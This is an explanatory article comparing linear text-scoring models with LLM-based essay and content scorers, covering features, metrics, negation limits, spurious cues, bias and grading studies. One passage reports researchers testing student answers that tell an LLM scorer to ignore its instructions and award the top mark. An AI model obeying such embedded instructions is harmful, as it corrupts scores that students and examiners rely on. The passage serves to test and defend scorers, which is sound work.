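# Linear text models and large language model scorers: traceable errors against opaque accuracy

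## What are a linear text model and a large language model scorer?

Automated text scoring uses a computer program to give a piece of writing a number or a label. Testing companies use it to score exam essays, online platforms to identify abusive posts, survey researchers to sort free-text answers into categories, and AI developers to assess web pages they might train a model on. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) traces the practice to 1966, when Ellis Page showed that a program's essay scores were indistinguishable from those of human raters. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL exams, has used its own program, e-rater, since 1999.

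A linear text model turns a text into a list of measurements, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers that has learned from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word. An LLM scorer is an LLM that someone has instructed or trained further to return a score. Anyone with a calculator can work out how much each measurement contributed to a linear model's score, but nobody can yet break down an LLM's score in this way.

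### From a text to features

A linear model works on features, which are measured properties of a text. The simplest features are counts of how often each vocabulary word occurs in the text. This representation is called a "bag of words" because it ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have identical counts.

Raw counts have an obvious flaw: the commonest words in almost any English text are "the", "of" and "and", which reveal little about it. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects for this by shrinking the count of any word that turns up everywhere:

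TF-IDF(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log(N / nₜ)

Here tf(t, d) is the frequency of word t in text d, N is the number of texts in the collection, and nₜ is the number of those texts that contain t. Only one of Shakespeare's 37 plays contains "Romeo", so its multiplier is log₁₀(37/1), or about 1.57. All 37 contain "good", so its multiplier is log₁₀(37/37) = 0 and the word gets no weight. Whether it makes sense to ignore such a word depends on the task, and "good" might be useful for scoring film reviews.

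Word pairs, or bigrams, recover a little of the lost word order. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of "love", which should count in a review's favour unless "don't" comes before it. If "don't love" is a separate feature, the model can give it its own weight. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million ordered pairs, so the list of features grows long even though a model keeps only the pairs that occur in its training texts.

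Hand-built features take more labour and there are fewer of them. The version of e-rater that Attali and Burstein describe has ten, covering grammar, usage, mechanics, style, organisation, development, vocabulary level, word length and two measures of how closely an essay's words resemble those in essays that people have already scored. The grammar feature illustrates the work involved. A detector looks for neighbouring words and parts of speech that occur together far less often than expected in edited English. The program counts these errors, adds 1, divides by the number of words and takes the logarithm. The 1 is added because many essays contain no errors, and those zeros would distort the distribution. Attali and Burstein point out that this gives a flawless short essay a worse rate than a flawless long one. The rate is 1/100 for a flawless essay of 100 words and 1/400 for one of 400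 words.

### The linear score

Once the text is a list of feature values x₁ to xₙ, the model computes

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each w is a weight and b is a constant. The product wⱼxⱼ is the contribution of feature j. Weights usually come from training: an algorithm scores texts that people have labelled and adjusts the weights step by step to bring the scores closer to the labels. They can also come from a committee. In e-rater, content experts may set them by judgement, and Attali and Burstein found that weights chosen without statistical optimisation did no worse than optimal ones.

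For a yes-or-no label, the model compares s with a threshold, commonly zero. The logistic function turns the same score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of s = 0 gives p = 0.5. Large positive scores give p close to 1, and large negative scores give p close to 0. A moderation team that wants to avoid false alarms can require p above 0.9, which means s above about 2.2. Essay scores on a scale of 1 to 6 need only rescaling and rounding, not the logistic step.

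Jurafsky and Martin work through a short film review using six features and assumed weights. The reviewer found the film hokey and second-rate but enjoyed it anyway.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words | 3 | 2.5 | +7.50 |
| Negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.00 |
| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.20 |
| First- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | +1.50 |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 0 | 2.0 | 0.00 |
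| Logarithm of length | 4.19 | 0.7 | +2.93 |
| Constant | | | +0.10 |
| **Score s** | | | **+0.83** |

The model gives a 0.70 probability that the review is positive, so it gets the label right, but the table shows weaknesses in how it reached that result. The word "no", which lowers the score by 1.2 points, comes from the phrase "virtually no surprises". The length of the text adds 2.93 points, and without them the total would be negative.

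These contributions are exact because the score is their sum and nothing else affects it. Changing the "no" feature from 1 to 0 would raise s by 1.2 in any text, whatever else the text contained. That figure comes directly from the calculation rather than from an estimate.

The contributions are exact for s but not for p. A rise of 1.2 in s lifts this review from 0.70 to 0.88, but would lift a review already at 0.992 only to 0.998. Each contribution also depends on where zero lies for its feature. A log-length of zero means a text one word long, so the +2.93 is measured against a single word, which is an odd baseline. Many systems, including e-rater, therefore standardise each feature, so that zero stands for the average text and a contribution measures distance from that average. If the grammar detector miscounts, the contribution still shows exactly how the wrong count entered the score.

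An exact contribution also doesn't prove that the feature matters in the world. Lipton (2016) warns in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that weights can be fragile. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or weak immunity. Each version's score can be split exactly into feature contributions, even though vaccination raises the score in one version and lowers it in another.

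### LLM scorers

An LLM can score a text without a list of features. The user writes a prompt containing the text and instructions, and the model generates a reply that includes the score. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024), a paper from ETS, includes such a prompt for GPT-4. The prompt contains the exam question, the rubric (the written criteria for each score), the student's answer, and a request for a score with three brief reasons. It also contains instructions to give a 0 to off-topic answers and to any answer that would frustrate a high school English teacher.

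In zero-shot prompting, the prompt contains no marked examples. One-shot and few-shot prompting add examples with their correct scores to the prompt, without changing the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). According to Casabianca and colleagues, the usual maximum was three examples because prompts had to be short. That limit no longer applies. *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) lists an input limit of about 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for GPT-5 and a million for Gemini 3 Pro, enough for hundreds of marked essays.

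Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training it on texts paired with human scores. The developer adjusts either the whole network or a small set of added "adapter" layers. Like a linear model, a fine-tuned scorer has learned to predict human ratings. A model given only a prompt has not been trained to do this, so the developer needs to check afterwards whether its scores agree with those of human raters.

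None of this yields a table like the one for the film review, mainly because of how the numbers in the model combine. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as layers of logistic regression classifiers, in which each layer applies a nonlinear function and passes its outputs to the next. What a word adds therefore depends on the words around it. Secrecy is also an obstacle with commercial models, but the table is missing even for open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect in full.

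Suppose, for example, that a score is x₁ × x₂ and both values are 1, so the score is 1. Setting either input to 0 lowers the score by 1, so each input seems to be responsible for the whole score, and the two shares add up to 2. One can split the credit equally, but only by convention. A linear model can handle this case by giving the pair its own named feature, as with "don't love". An LLM contains unnamed interactions like this among hundreds of words, across many layers. Casabianca and colleagues conclude that, with billions of parameters, there is no way to separate these interactions and connect them to the rubric.

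The reasons an LLM writes beside its score are also generated text, so they do not let a reader trace the score as the terms of a linear model's sum do. Jurafsky and Martin caution that a prompted model may be unable to explain its choice of label. In the ETS trial, content experts judged the written reasons accurate for 65% of the responses they reviewed.

### An ordering by transparency

Between the weighted sum and the prompt lie several intermediate designs. Casabianca and colleagues, who also compared e-rater with GPT-4 on real exam responses, arrange the ways of scoring a written answer from full transparency to none:

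1. A trained human rater applies the rubric.
2. A model predicts the human rating from hand-built features that match the rubric, such as grammar and development.
3. A model predicts it from general linguistic features, such as n-grams (runs of n neighbouring words) or the presence of keywords.
4. A model predicts it from embeddings, the long lists of numbers with which an LLM represents a text.
5. A user prompts an LLM with the answer and the rubric.

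The ordering is useful, but it combines two separate questions: whether a person can understand the inputs, and whether the score can be split into a contribution from each input. N-grams rank below hand-built features partly because there may be thousands of them and partly because developers tend to feed them into something more complicated than a regression. In a linear model, however, each n-gram's contribution is exact. A linear model on embeddings also gives exact contributions, but knowing that the 412th number added 0.3 tells a person nothing about the essay. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, count linear models as decomposable because each feature has a single weight whose sign and size show its effect. Lipton's stricter definition also requires each input to make sense on its own, which is necessary for errors to be traceable. Scorers that combine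 an LLM with named features do not fit neatly anywhere in the ordering.

The human rater's place at the top is disputable. Raters follow a written rubric, train on marked examples and can answer questions, which presumably earns them that place. But Lipton observes that people are not transparent in any sense he defines, because they explain their judgements after the event and the brain is as much a black box as a neural network. On that view, an LLM scorer replaces one opaque judge with another. The comparison is fair when the LLM replaces a human rater, but a testing body that already had e-rater would be giving up a scorer whose errors it could trace.

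### Tracing, predicting and repairing

"Interpretable" often covers three properties that don't always occur together. An error is traceable when someone can attribute the wrong score to named features. A class of errors is predictable when someone can tell in advance which texts the scorer will get wrong. An error is repairable when someone can change the scorer to score that text correctly without causing errors on other texts.

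Linear models have the first property almost by definition, provided that their features have meaningful names. They often have the second. E-rater's organisation feature compares an essay with a five-paragraph plan and gives no credit for main points beyond the third, so anyone who reads the description can predict that a fourth good point won't raise that feature's score. Repair is less certain. Suppose a bag-of-words model classifies a review containing "not good" as favourable, and the error is traced to the weight on "good". Lowering that weight corrects this review but worsens the scores of reviews that use "good" as praise. Although the error is fully traceable, no single weight suits both kinds of review, so the model needs a new feature.

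A testing body can find a weakness in an LLM scorer by experiment, and try to fix it, without knowing the mechanism behind it. Casabianca and colleagues tried answers that told the model to ignore its instructions and award the highest mark. This worked on some LLMs but not on others. They suggest that fine-tuning on such answers with a score of 0 might help.

As a linear model grows, its behavior becomes harder to predict, but its individual scores remain easy to trace. Suppose a model has 100,000 word weights. A 300-word essay contains at most 300 distinct words, so at most 300 contributions differ from zero, and sorting them by size puts the likely sources of an error at the top. Reading all the weights at one second each would take nearly 28 hours, and the reader would still have to imagine how the words occur together. Lipton says that a linear model with enough dimensions may be less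 transparent than a compact neural network. He is right about understanding the whole model, but a single disputed score is still easier to trace in the linear model, however large it is.

### Measuring how well a scorer does

Comparisons of the two kinds of scorer rest mainly on two statistics. For ordered scores, such as essay marks, the usual one is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) gives the standard definition, which in slightly different letters reads

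κ = 1 − (Σ dᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ dᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with dᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (ℓ − 1)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of texts to which one rater gave score i and the other gave score j. Eᵢⱼ is the expected number if each rater kept the same distribution of scores but assigned them to texts at random. The penalty dᵢⱼ grows with the square of the gap between i and j, and ℓ is the number of possible scores. On a scale of 1 to 6, a one-point gap has a penalty of 1/25 and a five-point gap has a penalty of 1, so one essay scored 6 by one rater and 1 by the other adds as much to the total penalty as 25 essays with one-point gaps. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1, and chance agreement gives κ = 0.

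QWK corrects for chance agreement. Of the 17,307 essays that Wang and colleagues used, 6,280 had a score of 3, so a program that gave every essay a 3 would be exactly right 36% of the time but have a QWK of 0. Because QWK measures only agreement, a high value does not guarantee good judgement. Attali and Burstein note that a program that uses only essay length can agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, and they rightly refuse to call such a program valid.

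Macro-F1 is the common metric for labels without an order, such as "abusive" and "acceptable". Precision (P) is the share of texts assigned to a class that belong to it, and recall (R) is the share of texts belonging to the class that are assigned to it. The F1 for a class is 2PR / (P + R), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all classes. Suppose 50 posts in 1,000 are abusive and a scorer labels every post acceptable. Its accuracy is 95%, but its F1 is 0.97 for acceptable posts and 0 for abusive ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.49.

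Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that researchers also use the name macro-F1 for a second formula, which averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them. The two formulas can give scores that differ by as much as 0.5. In one constructed case, a classifier that mislabels 10,000 of 10,200 texts scores 0.02 by the usual formula and 0.50 by the other. Opitz and Burst recommend the usual one. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, adds that even the usual formula does not treat all classes strictly equally, because the precision for one class depends on how common the others are. Macro-F1 scores are therefore not directly comparable between a collection where a tenth of the posts are abusive and one where half are.

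## What mistakes do linear text models make, and why?

Linear text models make two kinds of mistakes, faults and limits. A fault is a mistake that better weights on the same features would remove, so new training data can fix it. A limit is a mistake that no weights would remove, because a weighted sum of those features cannot give every text its right label. Fixing a limit requires new features or a different kind of model.

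### Why single words cannot handle negation

Take four very short reviews: "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad". A model counts these three words and labels a review favourable when its score is above zero. Let g, d and n be the weights of "good", "bad" and "not", and let b be the constant. To label all four reviews correctly, the model needs

- "good": b + g > 0
- "not bad": b + n + d > 0
- "not good": b + n + g < 0
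- "bad": b + d < 0

Adding the first two lines gives 2b + g + d + n > 0. Adding the last two gives 2b + g + d + n < 0. The same sum cannot be both positive and negative, so no such weights exist, however much training data the developer collects.

The word "not" would have to reverse the order of "good" and "bad", but adding its weight shifts both scores by the same amount. Changing the threshold doesn't help, since that only changes b. Dividing by the number of words doesn't help either, because "good" must score higher than "bad", which requires g > d, and "not bad" must score higher than "not good", which requires d > g. The model can therefore get at most three of the four phrases right. With g = 2, d = −2, n = −3 and b = 0, it gets all of them right except "not bad", which scores −5, lower than "bad" alone.

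In a long review, the other words will usually outweigh one "not bad". The limit probably matters most in headlines, social media posts and survey answers, where a single phrase can determine the label.

### What word pairs repair, and what they leave

The proof no longer applies if "not good" and "not bad" are added as separate features. Weights of +2 for "good", −2 for "bad", 0 for "not", −4 for "not good" and +4 for "not bad" then label all four reviews correctly.

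Adding word pairs to the model helps only with pairs that occur in the training texts. If "not dreadful" never occurs there, the model adds the separate weights for "not" and "dreadful" and classes the review as hostile, even if it has learned a weight for "not bad". The two words must also be next to each other. "Not a very good film" contains the pairs "not a", "a very", "very good" and "good film", but not "not good". Longer runs of words can link words that are further apart, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion ordered triples, and hardly any of them will occur in training often enough to get a sensible weight.

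"Sales of 9 million against a forecast of 8 million" is good news, and swapping the two numbers makes it bad news. Both versions contain the same words and the same pairs of neighbouring words, so a linear model built on words and pairs must give them the same score.

Irony is harder to classify. "Great, another sequel" may be sincere or sarcastic, and no scorer can tell which from the words alone. Often, though, general knowledge is enough to recognize irony. Most people know that a reviewer who "loved the part where the projector broke" did not love the film. An LLM scorer can use such knowledge, whereas a linear model would need a feature for it.

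Kirtac (2026), in *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading*, gives figures for several of these constructions. The study compares the Loughran–McDonald dictionary, a list of positive and negative words for financial texts, with several language models. One of them is LLaMA-3 8B, a small open-weight LLM from 2024, which Kirtac fine-tuned on about 700,000 news items. A dictionary of this kind is in effect a linear model with hand-set weights: +1 for a positive word, −1 for a negative one and 0 for everything else. Two annotators sorted 1,200 test articles by the kind of language in them. Kirtac's accuracies translate into these error rates:

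| Kind of language | Share of sample | Dictionary errors | LLaMA-3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain positive or negative wording | 22% | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Negation | 13% | 53.8% | 21.9% |
| Contrasting clauses | 18% | 56.2% | 19.7% |
| Statements about the future | 17% | 50.9% | 17.4% |
| Numbers | 16% | 48.1% | 22.6% |
| Ambiguous events | 14% | 52.8% | 24.1% |

The dictionary does much worse where meaning depends on how words combine, while the LLM's error rate changes little. The dictionary's error rate rises from 36% on plain wording to 56% on contrast, a difference too large to be chance in groups of roughly 264 and 216 articles. It is less certain that the dictionary does worse than a coin toss on contrast or negation, because there are so few articles.

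Kirtac balanced the sample between articles on which the models agreed and disagreed. This could have exaggerated the gap, but doesn't seem to have done so by much. Weighted by category, the sample gives accuracies of 80% for the LLM and 51% for the dictionary, close to the 79% and 50% on all 190,236 test articles.

The labels are a bigger problem. An article counts as positive if the company's shares beat the market over three days, whatever its tone. A dictionary can therefore classify good news correctly and still be marked wrong because the shares lagged the market. The LLM was also trained on these labels and the dictionary was not, so some of the gap comes from training rather than the form of the model. A linear model trained on the same articles would have been a fairer comparison.

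Some of the study's figures also cannot be right. Accuracy is a weighted average of the success rates on positive and negative articles, so it must lie between them, but the dictionary's accuracy of 0.503 is below both (0.511 and 0.524). The LLM's reported accuracy implies that about 67% of the articles were positive, but its reported precision implies about 51%. The pattern across categories matches what the algebra predicts, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

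### Clues that have nothing to do with the topic

A spurious feature occurs with a label in the training data without being a reason for it. The standard example is 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 18,000 posts from online discussion groups. *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, a tutorial for the machine learning library scikit-learn, trains a linear model on 2,034 posts from four of the groups. The five words with the largest average contribution towards the atheism group are "keith", "god", "atheists", "people" and "caltech". Replies in the group quoted the name and email address of Keith Allan Schneider, who posted from Caltech. The word "keith" would therefore raise the atheism score of a post about the guitarist Keith Richards.

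scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* shows how much such clues are worth. It uses naive Bayes, a linear model whose weights are logarithms of word frequencies in each class. Its macro-F1 is 0.88 on intact test posts and 0.77 once the headers, signatures and quotations are gone. Training on stripped posts as well doesn't recover the loss. About 0.11 of the original figure thus came from who was writing and how the software formatted the message.

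Ordinary testing would have missed this, because the held-out posts came from the same groups and contained the same clues. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a similar classifier that was 94% accurate on held-out posts but relied on words such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were from the atheism group. The classifier was not linear, so nonlinear models can have this weakness too. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, add that even punctuation can identify a group, because its regular contributors have their own habits.

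All of these are faults. A linear model doesn't have to give "keith" a large weight, and a weight of zero would work fine. In one experiment, deleting such words and retraining made the classifier work better on other texts.

### Identity words and toxicity

The same mechanism does more harm when the spurious feature is a word for a group of people. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained classifiers on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Early versions gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". In the training data, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall.

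These classifiers were neural networks, but the arithmetic for a linear model is easy to work out. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. Naive Bayes would start from a score of −2.24 for a comment whose words favor neither class and add 2.55 for "gay". The total of 0.31 corresponds to a probability of 0.58, so an otherwise neutral comment containing "gay" would be classified as toxic at a threshold of 0.5. A slide from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind this research, lists "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" with a toxicity score of 0.82.

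Dixon and colleagues then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented words. They tested the resulting model on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, built by putting different identity words into the same templates. AUC, the probability that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one, rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on these sentences and barely changed on ordinary comments (0.960 to 0.959). Adding the same number of random comments from Wikipedia articles gave no such gain. The improvement is modest, but it supports the view that the imbalance in the data caused much of the problem.

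Giving "gay" a high toxicity weight is mostly a fault in a linear model, because with the weight near zero the model can usually still detect an abusive comment from its other words. It has more trouble when the identity word is itself the insult, because the word has the same weight there as in a comment about a gay film festival.

### Word blocklists

A blocklist, which removes any page that contains a listed word, is a very crude linear model. Each listed word has a weight of −1, every other word has a weight of 0, the constant is 0.5, and the model keeps only pages with a positive score. A single listed word makes the score negative, and no other word on the page can raise it.

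*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined what such a list removed from C4, a collection of English web pages that developers have used to train large language models. The list, originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, cut the collection from 395 million pages to 365 million, removing about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged roughly 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

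Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 pages that the filter removed by vocabulary. Only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned science, medicine, law and politics. The filter also removed 42% of the pages that a dialect model classified as African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The dialect model was trained on tweets and may have misclassified many web pages, but measurement error is unlikely to explain all of a gap this large.

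Mentions of sexual orientation were especially likely to trigger removal. In a sample of 50 removed pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay", Dodge and colleagues judged 22% and 36% respectively to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the removals in that sample therefore had some justification.

Better weights would correct many of these errors. A trained linear model could give "patients" or "court" a positive weight to offset "sex", which a blocklist cannot do. But training does not always prevent such errors. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) cites work by Welbl and colleagues in which filtering with Perspective, Jigsaw's trained toxicity classifier, also disproportionately affected texts about and by marginalised groups. No set of word weights can handle every case. Dodge and colleagues note that a reclaimed slur is less offensive when a member of the targeted group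 uses it, and the text may not reveal who is speaking.

### A quality filter that learned a format

AI developers also use trained linear models to choose web pages for LLM training. One popular tool, fastText, represents each word as a list of numbers, averages those lists over the text and passes the average to a linear classifier. This is equivalent to giving each word a single weight, so the score is a constant plus the average weight of the words in the text.

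*DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on building better training sets, chose a fastText filter over several alternatives, including prompting an LLM. The filter's negative examples were random web pages. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that the positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, and from popular answers in a Reddit group where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier therefore learned to tell those two sources from the rest of the web, and it works as a quality filter only to the extent that good pages resemble those sources.

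Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, trained a fastText classifier on the same kinds of sources. They found many well-written texts among those given a 0% probability of high quality, particularly texts in the style of news articles, such as a report on fashion companies' donations during the Covid-19 pandemic. Many texts given a 100% probability, including the top-ranked one, were meaningless noise.

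Seo and colleagues suggest that news articles score low because news is common on the web but largely absent from the positive examples, so the classifier learned to associate its style with low quality. This is plausible but untested. Because the model is linear, anyone could check it by listing how much each word in one rejected article contributed to the score. Seo and colleagues give examples but no error rate, and they are proposing a rival filter. If they are right, the low scores are a mistake, and adding good journalism to the positive examples should raise the scores.

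The noise among the top-scoring pages looks more like a limit of the model. Seo and colleagues suspect that the code and mathematics in OpenHermes trained the classifier to favour symbols, and that the model is too small to distinguish meaningful symbols from nonsense. The way the score is computed supports this. When the features are single words, the score is an average of their weights, so shuffling a page doesn't change its score, and no real page can score higher than one that only repeats the highest-weighted word. Using word pairs as features penalises some kinds of nonsense, but a page can also repeat a high-scoring pair.

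### Polished essays with little to say

E-rater's features are far more sophisticated than word counts, but they too can miss things that matter to an essay's quality. Zhong, Hao and colleagues had ten LLMs write 2,000 essays on two GRE questions for *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (2024). Professional GRE raters, who didn't know that AI wrote the essays, scored them from 0 to 6, and e-rater scored the same essays. E-rater's average score was higher than the raters' for all ten LLMs. GPT-4o's essays, for example, averaged 4.67 from the raters and 5.32 from e-rater.

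For nine of the LLMs, the gap between the raters' average score and e-rater's was 0.3 to 0.8 points. For the weakest, the original Llama, it was 2.2 points, with an average of 1.82 from the raters and 4.04 from e-rater. E-rater gave about a third of Llama's essays a 5 or a 6, while the raters gave none of them either score.

Zhong and colleagues attribute this to almost flawless language combined with shallow content. The definitions of two features make that plausible, because neither measures the quality of the argument. In the version they used, "organisation" is the logarithm of the number of discourse units, the segments the program divides an essay into, and "development" is the logarithm of their average length. GPT-4o's averages of 2.457 and 3.794 correspond to about 12 units of 44 words each. The two features add up to the logarithm of the essay's length, in this case about 518 words.

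A linear text model scores an essay only from its feature values, so an insightful essay and an empty one with the same values get the same score. This limit comes from the choice of features rather than from adding them up, because a neural network given only the same numbers could not distinguish the two essays either.

Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, argues on behalf of ETS that these results do not mean e-rater is flawed. People who write accurate, well-organised prose often reason well too, so language features were useful indirect evidence of reasoning when only people wrote essays. AI breaks that connection, so the old weights inflate the scores of AI essays. Hao adds that the problem mainly affects unsupervised writing, since a supervised exam can keep AI out. This is a fair defence of the weights for human-written essays, but it implies that e-rater never measured reasoning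 directly. Reducing the weights on grammar and organisation would lower AI essays' scores, but it would also discard evidence that helps predict the scores of human-written essays.

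## What mistakes do large language model scorers make?

An LLM scorer has no list of weights to inspect, so researchers look for its mistakes by comparing its scores with human scores on many texts. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 such comparisons from January 2022 to August 2025. The quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) values taken from 38 of them ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many were below 0.70, a common target for automated scoring.

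The range within one study can be almost as wide. In a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, QWK varied from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and essays. Li and colleagues did not calculate an overall average, because some researchers report every result and others only their best. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were by far the most common models, so the figures are a poor guide to newer ones.

The errors behind such figures depend on how the scorer uses the scale, properties of the text that should not affect the score, how the user sets up the scoring, and the rubric.

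### Harsh, generous and middling scores

A scorer can put essays in roughly the right order and still misuse the scale. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, looked for this in five open-weight models: Llama 3.1 in three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), from 2024, and GPT-OSS in two (20 and 120 billion), from 2025. The models scored almost 40,000 essays from three collections, with no marked examples in the prompt:

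- ASAP 2.0 has 24,728 essays by American school students, each with one overall ("holistic") score from 1 to 6.
- ELLIPSE has 6,482 essays by learners of English, with separate ("analytic") scores from 1 to 5 for six traits, such as cohesion and grammar.
- DREsS has 8,487 essays, also by learners of English, with scores from 1 to 5 for content, organisation and language.

Every model scored too low on average in every collection. GPT-OSS 120B was the harshest, averaging 1.57 points below the human raters on ELLIPSE. Llama 3.1 70B agreed best with the human raters, ahead of the much larger 405B version, so size alone did not solve the problem. The 70B model was harsh mainly on language. With a short prompt, it scored grammar 1.04 points too low but cohesion only 0.12 points too low.

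Rearranging the definition of QWK shows how much damage a shift like this does:

κ = 2rσₕσₘ / (σₕ² + σₘ² + (μₕ − μₘ)²)

Here r is the correlation between human and model scores, σₕ and σₘ are their standard deviations (a measure of spread), and μₕ and μₘ are their averages. Llama 3.1 70B had a QWK of only 0.20 for grammar. Kucia and colleagues' figures for spread and bias imply a correlation of about 0.50, and a QWK of about 0.49 if the two averages had been equal. The model's lower average score therefore removed more than half of the agreement.

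Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters forgive grammar errors when the meaning is clear, and that the models may have defaulted to a native speaker's standard because the prompt did not describe the writers. They did not test either idea. If they are right, the models may be detecting real grammar errors, and their scores are wrong only in that the raters apply a different standard.

ChatGPT, by contrast, usually gave higher marks than humans in Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*. GPT-4o (from 2024) and GPT-5.1 Instant (from 2025) marked 50 first-year bioscience essays from a British university on seven criteria, under four set-ups. The human marks averaged 66.1 out of 100. In seven of the eight combinations of model and set-up, the LLM's average was higher, by up to 7.3 marks, though one of those differences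 was small enough to be due to chance. Times Higher Education reported this result under the headline *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026). In the eighth, GPT-5.1 Instant's average was 3.6 marks lower than the human average.

The LLMs' marks were also too close together. On individual criteria, their spread was only 28% to 76% of the human spread. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from a British research project, describes the same problem in newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology essays from three universities in 2026, and the spread of their marks was 47% to 82% of the human spread. They marked essays several points too low when the human mark was 75 and several points too high when it was 50.

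Some of that last effect would appear between any two markers who disagree. For an essay with human mark h, the expected LLM mark is

μₘ + r(σₘ/σₕ)(h − μₕ)

If human and LLM marks have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.6, essays that a human marks 15 above the human average will get LLM marks that are, on average, only 9 above the LLM's average. A second human marker would produce the same effect, because some essays owe their top marks to a generous first marker. The narrower spread of the LLM's marks is better evidence of crowding, since two human markers of similar reliability should have similar spreads.

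Kay and colleagues fitted a line to their data that predicts an LLM would give about 66 to an essay that a human marked at 50, and about 67 to one that a human marked at 80. Such a nearly flat line is hard to reconcile with their comment that LLMs may broadly recognise better and weaker essays. OpRaise found rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.65 between human marks and the combined marks of its three models, which imply a much steeper line, so the flatness may not extend to other essays. Kay and colleagues suspect that rubrics are partly to blame, because words such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding" give an LLM little basis for separating the top bands.

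Crowding matters most near a grade boundary. OpRaise's combined marks fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan.

### Length, vocabulary and machine-written text

People often give longer essays higher scores too, so a correlation between length and an LLM's scores does not prove a bias. It is more useful to compare that correlation with the human one on the same essays. For Llama 3.1 70B, Kucia and colleagues found a weaker correlation than the human one on ASAP 2.0 (0.47 against 0.71), about the same on DREsS (0.39 against 0.37) and a stronger one on ELLIPSE (0.33 against 0.18). They read the ASAP result as a sign that the model followed the rubric and did not reward length as people do. The weaker correlation could also come from random error in the model's scores, which would lower their correlation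 with everything, including length.

OpRaise found a more consistent effect in the 2026 models. Their marks rose with length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and the number of connecting words, while the human marks for the same essays had almost no relation to any of these. Vocabulary was the strongest predictor of the combined marks, mainly because of Gemini and Claude. The correlations were small, so the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* overstates the effect when it describes the models as rewarding "style over substance".

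An LLM scorer may also treat machine-written text differently from human writing. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 handwritten answers to 14 high school mathematics problems, which experts marked step by step. They then had several LLMs, most of them small, answer the same problems as students would, and experts marked those 224 answers too. Four stronger models, released between late 2025 and early 2026, scored both sets using the reference solution and its rubric.

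| Model | Exact score, student answers | Exact score, machine answers | Off by 2 or more, student answers | Off by 2 or more, machine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

All four models were more accurate on machine-written answers. Mao and colleagues call this a potential "in-group bias", but the name could mislead, because greater accuracy does not imply more generous marks and none of the four had written the answers it marked.

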